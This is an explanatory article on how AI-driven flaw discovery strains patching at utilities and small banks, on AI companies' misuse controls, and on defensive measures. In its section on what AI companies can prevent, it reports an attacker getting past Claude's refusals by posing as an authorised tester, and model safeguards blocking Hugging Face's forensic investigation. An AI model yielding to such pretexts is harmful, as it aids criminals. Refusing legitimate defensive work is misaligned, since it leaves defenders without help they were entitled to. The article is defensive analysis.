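Large companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July update and credited AI with the increase, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. Oracle fixed 1,449 that month, compared with 309 in July 2025. The backlog is therefore worst where few people are paid to deal with it. But even after Microsoft releases a fix, customers still have to install it.

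### Why utilities and small banks patch late

Installing a patch can cause an outage, so companies test it first and often have to schedule downtime. Cohen told Axios that most organisations need more than nine hours just to get the people who approve a patch together.

Utilities take longer still, because industrial systems often have fixed maintenance periods and built-in software that only the vendor can change, as Xiao and colleagues note. If a water plant stops for maintenance every 90 days, a patch that arrives at a random time waits 45 days on average. An attacker who needs nine hours then has nearly all of that time left to attack. Equipment that no longer gets patches stays exposed indefinitely.

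A small bank usually buys its main software from a supplier, so it may have to wait for the supplier to adapt and test a patch. The bank may have only a few technical staff, who also handle all its other IT work, and it can't easily stop payments during the day to install the patch.

Delaying a patch usually does no harm. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 newly published. If one patch in 50 interrupts payments, a bank that installs every patch immediately could suffer more outages from patches than from attacks. But the bank can't know which flaws attackers will choose, and a theft or a week without payments would do far more damage than an afternoon without them.

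### What AI companies can prevent

AI companies try to stop criminals from using their models by training the models to refuse harmful requests, banning accounts that misuse them, and reserving the most capable versions for people whose identity and work they have checked.

Refusals are unreliable because a criminal and an authorised tester can ask for exactly the same thing. The attacker who broke into Mexican government agencies got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be a tester. Strict refusals also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the AI agents that had broken into its systems, model safeguards blocked its forensic work, and it had to switch to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026). (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.)

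Verified access avoids this problem by checking who the user is instead of how a request is worded. In October, Anthropic expanded vetted security teams' access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards. But small organisations may find it harder to qualify than large ones, and a criminal who steals a vetted account gets the same access.

A ban does little to hinder an attacker who can easily get a new account. Secure Blink reports that Google found a market in anonymous access to commercial models, with software that registers accounts automatically. The company that bans an account can still examine its records, and such records have provided some of the best evidence of how attackers use AI.

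Bans and identity checks don't work on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, and anyone with the right skills can train its refusals away. In June, Axios reported that some open models already found flaws about as well as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But an attacker also needs to turn flaws into exploits, and in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.8 could do this for few of them, though it triggered most. Restricting the strongest models may therefore still hold attackers back at the hardest step until open models catch up.

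Controls thus give defenders time, perhaps months, and Glasswing was an attempt to use that time. Glasswing's value depends on how many fixes reach systems in use before attackers get similar models.

### Who gains

In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (June 2026), the heads of six cybersecurity agencies expect AI to improve defence "over time" but call the threat urgent. CyberScoop reads the statement as a prediction that hacking abilities like those of the leading models will become widely available within the year, despite AI companies' attempts to restrict them. The statement contains no data and is meant to make company boards act.

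Many specialists expect attackers to benefit first. Experts told Axios in July to expect a gap of two to three years between when attackers automate their work and when defenders see the benefits. Anthropic made a similar argument when it announced Mythos Preview, according to a summary on daily.dev, but with a less definite timeline. An attacker needs only one working flaw, doesn't have to test for side effects and loses little if an attempt fails, while a defender has to protect every system and keep it running.

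Garrity thinks defenders are already gaining more than attackers. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose 45%. A surge in published flaws is good for defenders if vendors find most of the new flaws and fix them first.

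These figures are a reason for less alarm, but they come too early to settle the argument. Glasswing began in April and the data end in June, and evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear. Harm can also grow while the percentage stays low. A 10% rise in exploited flaws is still an increase, and attackers don't need thousands of new flaws if a few dozen get them into the systems they want.

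In the long run, defenders have an advantage because fixes are permanent. If a program contains 200 serious flaws and its developer removes 100 a year while adding 20, the program will have 40 left after two years, and attackers using the same model as the developer will find fewer and fewer. Developers can also search new code before releasing it, and they can prevent some classes of flaw by using programming languages that manage memory safely.

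Faster discovery also makes it risky for spies to save a secret flaw for later, because someone else may soon find and fix it. IT Brief New Zealand notes that this could make matters worse at first, since attackers have a reason to use the flaws they know about before someone fixes them.

The long-run argument fails if developers add flaws as fast as they remove them. Pixee cites research that found about 15 flaws per codebase in AI-generated code, so the tools that remove old flaws may also be producing new ones. The argument also fails for equipment that never receives the fix. A browser that updates itself may become much safer within a few years, while a pump controller expected to run until 2040 becomes easier to attack. For banks, utilities and governments, the outcome probably depends more on how much of their old equipment they can update or replace than on whether they or the attackers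 have the better model.

### Measures that work with or without AI

The five countries' agencies recommend exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with unsupported equipment, restricting access, and preparing for incidents. They admit that these measures are not new. All of them work whether a person or an AI agent is attacking.

Disconnecting a controller from the internet helps most where patching is slow, because an attacker outside the network can't reach the controller even if a flaw goes unpatched for years. An intruder who gets into the network through another machine can still reach it, so the controller also needs to be separated from the office network.

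Organisations that can't patch everything quickly have to choose what to patch first. CISA now recommends patching in as little as three days when a flaw is already under attack, easy to exploit automatically, high in impact or exposed to the public. The usual ways of setting priorities are becoming less reliable. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, warned in July that defenders have less and less time to wait for confirmed attacks before patching widely used internet-facing products. Exposure is a better guide because an organisation can check it without predicting what attackers will do.

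A company can also switch off the vulnerable feature, or block outside access to it, until the patch is ready. If it does so 12 hours after disclosure, an attacker who had a working exploit at nine hours has three hours to use it instead of 327. Customers lose the service in the meantime, so somebody with the authority to shut it down has to be available at night and at weekends.

Multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, stops many attacks that use stolen passwords, however the attacker got them. It doesn't stop an exploit that bypasses the login. Limiting what each account can do reduces the damage in both cases, because the intruder has to get past another barrier to reach a bank's payment system or a utility's pumps.

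Some attacks will succeed before any patch exists, so organisations also have to practise recovery. A bank needs backups that an intruder can't alter, and a water utility needs staff who can run the pumps by hand.
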